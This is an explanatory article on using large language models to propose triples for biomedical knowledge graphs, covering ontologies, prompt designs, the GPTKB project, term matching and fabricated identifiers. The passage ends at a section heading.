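# Using large language models to propose facts for biomedical knowledge graphs

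## Biomedical knowledge graphs and why they are incomplete

A biomedical knowledge graph is a database that stores medical facts as a network. Each fact is written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "salbutamol, treats, asthma". The subjects and objects are entities (drugs, diseases, genes, symptoms) and form the nodes of the network, and each relation is a labelled edge from one node to another. Researchers use these graphs to look for new uses of existing drugs and to connect genes with diseases. Curators, who read papers and enter facts by hand, cannot keep the graphs complete, so some researchers have turned to large language models, which can write triples on request.

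Seven triples are enough for a small graph around asthma:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| salbutamol | treats | asthma |
| salbutamol | activates | beta-2 adrenergic receptor |
| propranolol | blocks | beta-2 adrenergic receptor |
| omalizumab | binds | immunoglobulin E |
| immunoglobulin E | contributes to | allergic asthma |
| allergic asthma | is a | asthma |
| asthma | has symptom | wheezing |

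Salbutamol is the drug in the common reliever inhaler, propranolol is a heart drug, and omalizumab is an antibody against immunoglobulin E, an immune molecule that drives allergic reactions.

*Biomedical Knowledge Graph*, a survey by Lu, Goi and colleagues (2025), represents a graph as G = (E, R, F), where E is the set of entities, R the set of relations and F the set of triples in the graph, with F ⊆ E × R × E. The asthma graph has eight entities and seven kinds of relation, which can form 8 × 7 × 8 = 448 triples, but it contains only seven. Most of the other 441 are nonsense, such as "wheezing, binds, propranolol". Graph builders exclude many of these with type rules, for example that only a drug can come before "treats" and only a disease after it.

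A few of the 441 candidates are true, though. Omalizumab treats allergic asthma, and the small graph lacks that triple. Another candidate, "propranolol, treats, asthma", satisfies the type rule but is dangerously wrong, because propranolol blocks the receptor that salbutamol activates and can bring on an asthma attack. Hallucination here takes the form of fabricated triples, which are well-formed and plausible but false triples written by a language model.

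### The main ontologies and graphs

The drug salbutamol is known as albuterol in the United States, so a graph that took its names straight from papers would have two nodes for it, with the facts split between them. Ontologies are curated vocabularies meant to prevent this by giving each concept an identifier and listing its synonyms. They also define which relations a concept can have to others. Many of these are "is a" relations, which let software apply facts about a general concept to more specific ones. For example, since allergic asthma is a kind of asthma, software can infer that it shares the symptom of wheezing.

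The largest of these resources is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), maintained by the US National Library of Medicine. It merges other vocabularies and links their different names for the same thing. According to NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026), the May 2026 release covers about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies, or roughly five names per concept.

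SNOMED CT, one of those 195, is a health-record vocabulary of more than 350,000 concepts. SNOMED International maintains it and issues new editions monthly, partly in response to requests from users.

The Gene Ontology, maintained by a consortium of research groups, describes what genes do. It consists of terms for functions, processes and locations in the cell, and annotations that each link a gene product to a term. In June 2026 it had 38,263 terms and 14.7 million annotations, according to Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026), a notice to users about changed file names.

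The Disease Ontology is smaller, with 12,079 disease classes in its March 2026 release (Human Disease Ontology, *DiseaseOntology/HumanDiseaseOntology*, 2026). A team based at the University of Maryland School of Medicine runs it.

PrimeKG is a knowledge graph that links drugs, genes, diseases and symptoms in one network. Payal Chandak, Kexin Huang and Marinka Zitnik of Harvard published it in 2023. They merged 20 existing resources into a graph of about 129,000 nodes and four million relations, covering some 17,000 diseases. It has separate edges for a drug's approved uses, its off-label uses and its contraindications, so it can record that salbutamol treats asthma and that propranolol is contraindicated for people who have it. Facts missing from all 20 resources are also missing from PrimeKG.

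Researchers can use any of these resources as a reference graph, which is an existing graph or ontology that they compare with the triples a model generates.

### Why they lag behind the literature

PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, gained 1,567,478 citations in the 2023 fiscal year, or about 4,300 a day, according to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics*. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025) reports that the Gene Ontology's curators took new experimental annotations from roughly 15,000 papers over three years. PubMed adds that many citations in under four days. This comparison exaggerates the backlog, since most medical papers contain no findings about gene function, but some of the 15,000 were older papers that curators had not previously covered.

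Annotations are incomplete even for human genes, the best-studied part of the ontology. The Consortium's reviewed set, which also includes functions inferred from related genes in other species, has at least one annotation for 84% of human protein-coding genes. Only 47% have annotations for all three aspects: what the gene's product does, where in the cell it does it, and which larger process it serves.

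Besides reading new papers, curators write definitions and revise or remove existing entries. *The DO-KB knowledgebase 2026 update* (Baron, Sánchez-Beato Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Disease Ontology curators research and write every definition by hand and attach its sources. They added 607 terms in two years. They also reviewed all 135 entries in the viral disease branch and revised 129 of them. The Gene Ontology shrank over three years, as its editors added 768 terms and retired 4,173 that were redundant, imprecise or outside its scope. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT May 2026 International Edition* (2026) reports that editors reworked about 90 concepts so that obesity would mean excess body fat and not simply high weight.

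Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network*, call the underlying problem "knowledge drift", in which a graph that was accurate when built becomes outdated as the science and vocabularies change. Their paper grew out of a 2025 meeting of 88 participants, held under the auspices of a working group at the US National Institutes of Health. It concludes that peer review of whole graphs is valuable but too labour-intensive to scale. Wu, Liu and colleagues want each triple to carry provenance, a record of its source and evidence, partly so that curators can find outdated facts.

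Some of the incompleteness is deliberate. Machine-learning methods can already predict the functions of many unstudied genes from their sequences, but the Gene Ontology Consortium leaves those predictions out because it judges them not yet precise enough.

Differences in scope produce another kind of gap. The Monarch Initiative's *Mondo Disease Ontology*, built to reconcile several other vocabularies, lists 23,214 human diseases, nearly twice as many as the Disease Ontology. Much of the difference probably lies in rare and inherited conditions, which make up most of Mondo's list. The difference in counts therefore doesn't show that the Disease Ontology team overlooked half of all human diseases.

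Totals can mislead in the same way when compared over time. Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) reported 8.9 million annotations across 5,557 species. Three months later, there were 14.7 million annotations but only 171 species. These differences mainly reflect a change in what the release covered, not in what was known about biology.

A fact can also be missing because the editors chose to record it at a more general level. Rheumatoid arthritis can affect the costochondral joints, which connect the ribs to their cartilage. Baron and colleagues explain that the Disease Ontology links the disease to "skeletal joint" in general, because listing each joint would be impractical. A search for a direct triple between rheumatoid arthritis and the costochondral joint therefore finds nothing. Software cannot safely infer the triple by assuming that a disease of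 skeletal joints affects every joint, because the same assumption would link craniosynostosis, a disorder of the joints of the skull, to the ribs.

### What a missing triple means

A triple missing from a knowledge graph can be interpreted in two ways. Under the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalised in 1978, anything the database does not contain is false. This suits a hospital's list of current inpatients, where a missing name means that the person is not an inpatient. Under the open-world assumption, a missing triple is unknown. OWL, the web language in which both the Gene Ontology and the Disease Ontology circulate, uses the open-world assumption, which is also the better choice for medicine for the reasons given in the previous section. The asthma graph lacks both "omalizumab, treats, allergic asthma", which is true, and "propranolol, treats,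 asthma", which is false, and their absence does not show which is which.

Most resources contain almost nothing except positive statements. Gene Ontology curators can mark an annotation with "NOT" to record that it is false, but such entries are a small minority.

Scores in this field depend on whether a triple missing from the graph is treated as false or as unknown. Precision is the share of proposed triples that are correct. Measuring it directly requires experts to check each triple, so many studies instead report measured precision, the share of proposed triples found in the reference graph. Suppose a model proposes 100 triples, 60 of which are in the graph, and experts find that 15 of the other 40 are true. If the 60 matches are also correct, precision is 75%, but measured precision is only 60% because it relies on a closed-world reading, which counts the 15 true triples missing from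 the graph as false. Measured precision can also be too high if the graph contains outdated facts and the model repeats them.

Recall, the share of the relevant known triples that the model produced, is similarly limited because it counts only triples that curators have entered so far. If the graph holds 200 relevant triples and the same model produced 60 of them, its recall is 30%.

The 15 true triples in this example are undocumented relations, meaning true relations that are missing from the reference graph. Most would probably be uncurated, which means they appear in the literature but not in the graph, as with omalizumab in the asthma graph. More ambitiously, researchers hope a model might propose unpublished relations, which are true but had not been reported in any publication when the model was trained. To look for these, they use a time-split test, in which they train a model only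 on material from before a cutoff date and test it on relations first published afterwards.

### Language models as a source of triples

A large language model is a neural network that calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is in a given text. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until these predictions fit a very large body of writing. To produce an answer, software picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The medical information the model retains is spread across its parameters, so a curator cannot inspect it as a table of facts or reliably tell from the parameters which paper a fact came from.

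Most early studies used BioGPT or GPT-4. BioGPT, which Renqian Luo and colleagues at Microsoft Research released in 2022, was trained on about 15 million PubMed titles and abstracts. It has 347 million parameters, which was small even for 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a general model trained on a far wider range of text, and OpenAI did not disclose its size. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so their results are better evidence about the method and its typical errors than about what a model can do at the end of 2026.

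Researchers get triples from such models in two ways. In generation from memory, they might ask which drugs treat asthma without supplying any source text, and the model produces triples from what it learned in training. In extraction from text, they supply a document, such as the report of an asthma trial, and ask for the triples it contains. Extraction can find only what is in the supplied documents, whereas generation can draw on anything the model learned from millions of papers, including ones no curator has read, so it appeals to people with incomplete graphs.

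A triple that a model produces from memory lacks provenance, because it comes with no source passage. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) points out that a model that extracts triples from text can return the passage behind each one, so a person can compare the two.

In practice, a model given a source text may still draw on its memory. In a small question-answering experiment by TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues, the software sometimes failed to retrieve the evidence a question needed. A capable model could still answer from memory, so retrieval appeared to have worked when it had failed. Similarly, a model extracting facts from a trial report may add a familiar fact about asthma that the report never mentions.

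### Completion and validation

Computer scientists were filling gaps in graphs well before language models. Their standard task, called completion or link prediction, starts from a triple with one part missing, such as "?, treats, allergic asthma". A method scores every entity in the graph as a candidate for the missing part, then ranks the candidates. This task differs from judging a complete triple that a language model has generated.

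TransE, a well-known example that Lu and colleagues describe, represents each entity and relation as a vector, or list of numbers. It adjusts the vectors so that, in a true triple, the subject vector h plus the relation vector r is close to the object vector t (h + r ≈ t). A triple's score is −‖h + r − t‖, the negative of the distance between h + r and t, so the best candidates have scores closest to zero.

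Evaluators test a method by hiding some known triples and checking how high it ranks the correct answers. One common measure, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so ranks of 1 and 4 give (1 + ¼) / 2 = 0.625. Another, Hits@K, is the share of queries in which the correct answer is among the top K. Evaluators usually remove other known answers from the list before computing these scores. For example, if the hidden answer to "?, treats, asthma" is omalizumab, a method should not be penalized for ranking salbutamol higher, because salbutamol also treats asthma.

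A method can score well without inferring anything. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues note that FB15k, an early general-purpose benchmark, stored many facts in both directions, so a method that had seen who directed a film could "predict" which film that person had directed. A medical graph with both "treats" and "treated by" would allow the same shortcut.

Completion can rank only the entities already in the graph. Tezepelumab, a newer antibody for severe asthma, is not a node in the small graph, so completion could never suggest it, whereas a language model can name it. Completion also always ranks some candidate first, even when none is right. For example, propranolol might rank high on a list of asthma drugs because it shares a receptor with salbutamol, although it does not treat asthma.

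Validation means deciding whether a finished triple is true and fit to enter the graph. The decision is yes or no, and ranking above other candidates is not enough for a triple to pass. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues divide the decision into whether the source text supports the triple, whether the triple obeys the ontology's rules on relations and types, and whether it contradicts anything already in the graph. The false triple "Propranolol, treats, asthma" passes the last two checks in the small asthma graph because that graph has no triple about contraindications. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the graph, which a triple generated from memory does not include.

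## How a model is prompted to write triples

A model that generates a triple from memory has no source passage to work from, so researchers control what it writes mainly through the prompt. Most prompts follow one of four designs, which differ in how much of the triple the researcher fills in beforehand. That amount largely determines which errors the model makes.

### Completing a sentence

The oldest prompt design is an unfinished sentence that the model completes, such as "Penicillin is produced by the fungus". The prompt already contains the subject and the relation, so software only has to extract the object, such as "Penicillium rubens", from the start of the continuation. Fabio Petroni and colleagues popularised this format in 2019 with LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences derived from existing triples. The format suits models like BioGPT, which continue text but have not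 been trained to follow instructions.

The wording presupposes that the substance comes from a fungus. Chemists make salbutamol synthetically, but the most probable next words after "Salbutamol is produced by the fungus" may still be the name of a fungus, and the software then stores a false triple. The format also yields only one object at a time. "Asthma is treated with" has dozens of true endings, but a single continuation supplies one of them, or a phrase such as "a combination of medicines" that matches no entity.

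### Listing facts about one concept

Models that follow instructions can write many triples at once. The researcher supplies the subject, and the model fills in both relations and objects. *GraphCare* (2023), for example, asks for as many relationships as possible around a concept from health records. A more cautious prompt for asthma might read:

> List what you know about asthma as triples (subject, relation, object). Use short names and put one object in each triple. Include at least one "is a" triple. If you do not know the subject, return an empty list.

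Many providers let developers restrict a model's output to a fixed format, such as a list of three-field records, which software can parse without guesswork. The asthma prompt might produce these eight triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| asthma | is a | chronic respiratory disease |
| asthma | has symptom | wheezing |
| asthma | has symptom | shortness of breath |
| asthma | treated by | albuterol |
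| asthma | treated with | inhaled corticosteroids |
| asthma | treated with | omalizumab |
| asthma | triggered by | pollen |
| asthma | affects | about 260 million people |

None of the eight is plainly wrong, but several need work before they could enter a graph. Albuterol has to be matched to salbutamol, and "treated by" and "treated with" are one relation under two names. The last object is a quantity rather than an entity that other facts could describe. Omalizumab suits only some patients, mainly those with allergic asthma that other drugs control poorly, and a three-field record has no place for that condition. A fixed format ensures that each answer has three parts, but it doesn't make the answer true, and it can exclude a qualification that would have appeared in a sentence.

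Researchers can also fix the relations in advance. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked three models for facts about 10,000 Wikipedia subjects under six prompt formats, and checked the triples against Wikipedia and other web pages. Standard sets of relations raised precision substantially but lowered recall. This can suit a graph with a settled list of relations, though it will miss true facts that fit none of them. In one of the six formats, the model first lists relevant relations, then gives the objects for each one separately, and may answer "don't know". This format needs many more requests per subject.

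### Asking yes or no about a pair

In the third design, the researcher writes the whole triple as a question, such as "Does allergic rhinitis directly cause asthma?" Software adds the triple to the graph if the answer is yes. The model cannot introduce an unknown entity or an oddly named relation, and its answer is trivial to parse, but somebody has to think of the pair of entities first.

Yes-or-no questions can lead a model to mistake association for causation. Allergic rhinitis and asthma often occur in the same people, and a model that has seen the two names together in thousands of papers may answer yes to almost any question that links them, even when cause and effect are swapped. Asking about each direction separately exposes such contradictions. Researchers also try to prevent them through the wording of the prompt, for instance by telling the model to answer no when a causal link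 is only indirect.

### Recursive expansion

The fourth design repeats the listing prompt, using each new object as the next subject. Starting from asthma, a model might name immunoglobulin E, then mast cells, then histamine. The researcher supplies only the first concept, called the seed, and gets back a connected graph.

*MedG–KRP* (Rosenbaum, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a small version that stops after two rounds. For each concept, the model names at most three direct causes and three direct effects. The first round adds at most 6 nodes to the seed, and the second adds at most 6 for each of those, so the graph has at most 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 nodes. The model then answers yes-or-no questions to find missing edges. For a 43-node graph, checking every directed pair takes 43 × 42 = 1,806 queries.

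In general, if each concept leads to b new ones, d rounds give at most N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ nodes and N(N − 1) directed pairs. With b = 6, the numbers grow as follows:

| Rounds | Maximum nodes | Requests for causes or effects | Yes-or-no queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 42 |
| 2 | 43 | 14 | 1,806 |
| 3 | 259 | 86 | 66,822 |
| 4 | 1,555 | 518 | 2,416,470 |

Finding the nodes takes few requests, and nearly all of the work is checking the pairs. Real graphs are somewhat smaller than the maximum because concepts recur. If a model names pollen as a cause of asthma, it will probably name asthma as an effect of pollen. If the seed is named again in this way for all six neighbours, the second round adds only 30 nodes and the maximum falls to 37. GPT-4's asthma graph had 36 nodes and 98 edges. The 14 requests for causes and effects could have produced at most 42 of those edges, so at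 least 56 came from the yes-or-no stage.

That stage is risky because most pairs have no causal link. Suppose 80 of the 1,806 pairs are truly linked, and a model labels all 80 as linked, along with 2% of the other 1,726. It adds about 35 false edges, which lowers precision to about 70%.

In a recursive search, a fabricated object can become the subject of further fabricated facts, and a vague object can lead the search off topic. The software also has to recognise when two names mean the same thing, or it will explore "albuterol" and "salbutamol" as separate drugs.

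### GPTKB, a large general graph

The best-documented large case is GPTKB, a general rather than medical graph that Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. Its largest classes are people, films and companies. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,000 random entities from a later version by topic and found that 0.0% were about health. The graph may well contain some medicine, because a sample of that size could miss a share of up to about 0.3%, or some 18,000 of the 6.1 million entities. The prompt is probably part of the reason for the shortage. It tells the model to return an empty list when the subject is not a named entity (something like a person, an organisation or a work of art), which, read strictly,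 excludes a subject such as asthma.

In the first of two phases, elicitation, Hu and colleagues started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer whose 1945 essay anticipated hyperlinks. They asked the model for triples about Bush, then had the same model pick out the named entities among the objects to use as the next subjects. Early attempts without a good filter had drifted into translations and facts about words. By sending up to 100 batches of 10,000 subjects at once, they completed ten layers of subjects in 27 hours. This phase produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

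The second phase, consolidation, cleaned up the output without using an outside vocabulary. The model had used 788,000 different relation names, including "instanceOf" and "isA". Software converted each name into a vector, giving similar vectors to names with similar meanings. It then merged each name into the most similar of the more frequent names if their similarity passed a threshold, which was looser for rare names. That left 567,000 relations. The same procedure cut 103,000 class names to 4,715, which the model arranged into a hierarchy. The software also merged entries for people if they had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common.

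Consolidation missed some duplicates and created some errors. The river Elbe appears under several names, with lengths of both 1,094 and 1,091 km. Ghosh and colleagues found that software had merged "founder" with "founder of" in the later version, which reversed the meaning of some triples. In a medical graph, merging "causes" with "caused by" would reverse cause and effect in some triples about diseases and their symptoms.

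Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built that later version, *GPTKB v1.5*, by repeating the process with GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models of mid-2025. In both projects, they checked 1,000 random triples automatically by retrieving short web extracts for each one and having another language model judge whether the extracts supported it.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 |
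| Triples | 101 million | 100 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 |
| True | 31% | 75.5% |
| Plausible but unconfirmed | 61% | 5% |
| Implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% |

The 8% in the bottom row is a minimum for the first graph's share of false triples, because the web extracts neither confirmed nor refuted most of its triples, and many of those may have been false. The extracts left far fewer of the second graph's triples undecided, so the row is not good evidence that the stronger model did worse. A manual check of 100 of the second graph's triples found almost the same share correct, 75%, with 14% wrong and the rest impossible to decide, mostly because they made no sense. Comparisons on about 20,000 entities per model also favour larger models, with web extracts confirming 38% of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from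 Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o.

Errors do not seem to simply compound with each layer. In the first graph, the share of entities that a web search could confirm fell with distance from the seed, then levelled off at about 70%. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant decline in the accuracy of GPT-4.1's triples, even though fewer and fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata, the large public knowledge graph. They also sorted by hand 50 triples that they could not verify. In 32 of these, a genuine subject had the wrong object, usually something closely related to the right one. Nine others had doubtful subjects, and nine had doubtful relations. Checking that an entity exists would therefore miss most errors of this kind.

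The triples are also inconsistent with one another. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse must be true, but the graph contained both directions for only 16% of spouse triples. Similarly, a list prompt about asthma could return salbutamol while a list prompt about salbutamol leaves out asthma.

### Quotas, empty answers and temperature

A quota such as "give ten" sets the number of triples before anyone knows how many true ones exist. If a rare disease has three known treatments, a model that lists ten different ones cannot exceed 30% precision. Asthma has dozens of treatments, so the same quota limits recall instead. With an upper limit and no minimum, like the three causes and three effects in *MedG–KRP*, the model doesn't have to invent triples to reach a required number.

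Even a suggested number of triples can act as a quota. Hu and colleagues found that, without guidance, models returned similar numbers of triples for famous and obscure subjects. They therefore suggest in their prompt 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities, nearly 30% of the total, had 10 triples, and another 66,000 had 50. These round numbers probably reflect the prompt more than what the model had learned. Popularity is also a poor guide to how many triples to request in medicine, because a little-known disease may have a thoroughly studied genetic cause.

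Changing the wording does not give precise control, though. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski also varied how many triples they requested, and found that trying to trade precision for recall through the prompt had only a limited effect.

A prompt can let the model return nothing instead of inventing an answer. GPT-4o-mini returned an empty list for half of the 5.8 million subjects in the first GPTKB run. It still wrote triples about many subjects that probably do not exist, including a series of fictional officers with names like "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". Web searches could not verify 17% of the subjects in the graph. In a separate test, Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing reverse of 100 spouse triples. It gave the right spouse in 9% of cases, nothing in 13% and a fabricated answer in the rest.

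An empty answer is also ambiguous. If a model lists no drugs for a disease, there may be none, or the model may not have learned of any. Under the open-world assumption, software should record neither conclusion.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. The model gives every possible next word or word fragment i a score zᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

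pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the model has only two possible words, "salbutamol" with a probability of 0.8 and "theophylline" with 0.2. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. At T = 0, software always takes the highest-scoring word. A low temperature makes improbable words rarer, but if the model's most probable answer is false, it also makes that false answer more likely to appear. Rosenbaum and colleagues chose 0.05 instead of 0 so that, if an answer came back in the wrong format, asking again could produce a different one.

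### Whether recursion stops, and whether it repeats

Both GPTKB runs ended only because the researchers stopped them after ten layers. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested whether recursion ever runs out of new subjects, using three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, a German share index. They told the model to return nothing for subjects outside the topic. All 30 standard runs, in English with GPT-4.1-mini, stopped within about three hours. The Babylon runs averaged 1,670 named entities and 11,671 triples.

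Runs with other settings did not always finish. When Giordano and Razniewski ran the Babylon prompts in ten languages, the Italian, German and French runs had not finished after 96 hours. They kept producing slightly different phrases for the same thing, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". A medical run could do the same with "asthma in children" and "asthma in young children". Of five other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished in about an hour, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B did not finish. Llama 4 Scout had written 2.5 million triples by the time the researchers stopped it, some of them about Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Teuken kept adding the same syllable to a king's name, and each longer version counted as a new entity.

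Identical runs produced graphs of similar size but different contents. Giordano and Razniewski measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of entities in both runs divided by the number in either. The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the television series and 0.51 for the share index. For two runs of equal size, an index of 0.33 means that each shares about half of its entities with the other, although they describe it as about a third of the elements matching. Some mismatches were only differences in wording, since 58% to 69% of entities had a very close match in meaning. Overlap was higher for well-known entities. For Babylon, it was 0.51 among the most popular quarter and 0.22 among those not in Wikidata.

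These runs all used a temperature of 0. Raising it to 1 barely changed the Babylon overlap, which was then 0.32, so deliberate randomness doesn't explain most of the variation. Hosted models can give different answers even at 0, partly because of small rounding differences between computations, and recursion magnifies the effect. A run that leaves out one object may never reach the branch of the graph beyond that object.

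The choice of seed mattered just as little, with an overlap of 0.33 across ten starting points. Language mattered a great deal. After machine translation into English, the overlap between runs in different languages was only 0.06, although poor translation explains some of the difference. The overlap between the models that finished was 0.27.

Models still differ widely in how many triples they write. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) ran eight models on Babylon with the same tool, and the average ranged from 10 triples per explored entity for Llama 3.3 70B to 106 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Users can limit depth, running time and cost, so a run that would never stop by itself need not become expensive. The tool's output can also record how the software matched each name, but it doesn't include evidence that a triple is true. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from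 Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) presents a 38-million-triple successor to GPTKB, built from GPT-5.1, that also lacks this evidence.

Running the process several times and keeping what recurs can produce a more stable graph. Giordano and Razniewski kept the triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs. In a related test, they kept only the entities common to three runs, and the share of entities with a close match in another such set rose from 58% to 75%. They did not test whether the remaining triples were more accurate. This filter would keep errors that the model makes consistently, and it might remove a correct but obscure fact that appears in only one run. Such facts may be the most useful to curators trying to fill gaps in a medical graph.

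## Matching generated terms and relations to ontology entries

A generated triple is only text, so before software can add "albuterol, relieves, bronchial asthma" to a graph, it has to find the matching nodes, salbutamol and asthma, and the matching edge label, "treats". This takes five steps, each of which can fail.

| Step | Example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the term | picks "albuterol" out of "inhaled albuterol as needed" | stores "wheezing and a tight chest" as one symptom |
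| Find synonyms | treats albuterol as salbutamol | reads "MS" as multiple sclerosis where it meant mitral stenosis, a heart valve disease |
| Assign an identifier | looks up the entry for salbutamol | attaches another drug's identifier |
| Choose a permitted relation | maps "relieves" to "treats" | maps "is linked to" to "causes" |
| Fix the direction | turns "asthma, treated by, salbutamol" round | renames "treated by" as "treats" but leaves asthma as the subject |

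Entity linking is the task of finding the ontology entry that matches a generated name. The simplest method looks for an exact match among the ontology's names and synonyms. If there is none, software can turn the generated name and every ontology name into vectors and rank the entries by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Names with opposite meanings, such as "hypertension" and "hypotension", can still have similar vectors, so a person or a language model usually chooses from the nearest entries.

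Type rules catch some reversed triples, but not those with a disease at both ends, such as "asthma, causes, allergic rhinitis". A model can still misuse or reverse relations when given a list of permitted ones, as the *GraphMERT* study (2025) found with relations from the UMLS.

Small error rates add up because matching a triple takes eight decisions: three for each of its two terms, one for the relation and one for the direction. If each decision is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight are right for only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of triples.

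### Matching ChatGPT's terms

Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, had ChatGPT write thousands of pairs linking diseases to drugs, symptoms and genes. For symptoms, they asked GPT-4o for ten pairs at a time in JSON and gave one example (a "one-shot" prompt), which paired the disease "Epistaxis" (DOID:11734) with the symptom "Nosebleed" (SYMPTOM:1080). Epistaxis is the medical word for a nosebleed, so the example links a term to its own synonym. They also asked for "associations" without naming a relation, although they define a disease–drug pair as a disease and a drug used to treat or manage it.

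They aimed for 5,000 pairs of each type and got 5,466 for symptoms, 5,008 for genes and 2,625 for drugs. Software then searched for each term among the names and synonyms in the relevant ontology: the Disease Ontology, the Symptom Ontology, the Gene Ontology with its annotations, or ChEBI, an open ontology of chemical entities with more than 195,000 entries.

| Pairs | Term | Matched a name | Matched a synonym | Matched either |
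|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease–drug | disease | 93% | 87% | 98% |
| | drug | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Disease–symptom | disease | 97% | 82% | 99% |
| | symptom | 49% | 25% | 61% |
| Disease–gene | disease | 88% | 97% | not combined |
| | gene name | 80% | | |
| | genetic process | 96% | | |

The 88–98% range for genetic information in the study's summary leaves out the 80% for gene names. Symptoms scored much lower than everything else, at 49% by name and 61% with synonyms.

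Hamed and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to wording. ChatGPT wrote "sad mood" where the ontology has "depression", and "rapid weight loss" where it has "weight loss". It also combined symptoms, such as a bull's-eye lesion and a rash. A symptom with no match in the ontology may therefore still be correct.

Looser matching would link some of these terms correctly and others incorrectly. For example, a person in a sad mood may not have depression. The researchers also list "seizures" as ChatGPT's wording for the ontology's "febrile convulsion", which is a seizure caused by fever. Software that linked every mention of seizures to that entry would incorrectly list fever-induced seizures as a symptom of epilepsy.

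### Fabricated identifiers

The prompt asked for each term's identifier as well as its name, and the identifiers were often invalid or redundant. In the preprint of their study, Hamed and colleagues included three disease–drug records as samples:

| Disease | Identifier given | Drug | Identifier given | Drug's real identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | DOID:1612 | carbamazepine | CHEBI:33897 | CHEBI:3387 |
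| asthma | DOID:2841 | zidovudine | CHEBI:10177 | CHEBI:10110 |
| hypercholesterolemia | DOID:0050425 | fluoxetine | CHEBI:5118 | CHEBI:5118 |

The correct identifiers for carbamazepine and zidovudine come from their ChEBI entries, and the one for fluoxetine comes from a copy of its ChEBI record in ZFIN, a zebrafish database. Both wrong drug identifiers are similar to the correct ones. The one for carbamazepine has an extra 9, and the one for zidovudine has the correct first three digits.

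The identifiers for breast cancer and asthma are correct, but DOID:0050425 belongs to a different condition in the Disease Ontology, restless legs syndrome. Software that used only the identifiers would store "fluoxetine, treats, restless legs syndrome", although fluoxetine can make restless legs worse.

The other samples have similar errors. Two of them give diabetes the identifier DOID:11723, which is the Disease Ontology's identifier for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Another gives hypertension DOID:9351, which belongs to diabetes, even though the same preprint reproduces the real entry for hypertension, DOID:10763.

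ChatGPT gave headache, frequent urination and shortness of breath the consecutive identifiers SYMPTOM:1001, 1002 and 1003. Real Symptom Ontology identifiers look like SYMP_0000363, which appears in NCBS's *Muscular Dystrophy, Duchenne*, a database page from an Indian research centre. ChatGPT was probably following the pattern of the example in the researchers' prompt, SYMPTOM:1080, so the prompt may have caused some of the invalid identifiers.

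Checking that an identifier exists would miss the restless legs error, because DOID:0050425 is a real entry. To catch it, software has to retrieve the entry's name and compare it with the name the model generated. It's simpler to discard the model's identifiers and look up new ones using the generated names.

Models also make many errors when asked for medical codes, which hospitals use for billing and statistics. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Ali Soroush and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave models the official descriptions of more than 27,000 codes and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4 did best, with exact matches for 46% of codes in ICD-9-CM, an older American set of diagnosis codes, 34% in its successor ICD-10-CM, and 50% in CPT, a set of procedure codes. An error of one digit can change the diagnosis, since in ICD-10-CM J45.909 is uncomplicated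 asthma and J45.901 is asthma with an acute flare-up.

In a later Mount Sinai study, *Assessing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (2025), Eyal Klang and colleagues used 500 emergency visits and had models retrieve similar coded diagnoses before choosing a code. Reviewers preferred the models' codes more often than the ones hospital staff had entered. The models started from doctors' notes rather than official descriptions, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Current models have probably memorized more codes than GPT-4 had, but a lookup takes little compute and doesn't depend on what a model has memorized.

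### Real terms in false triples

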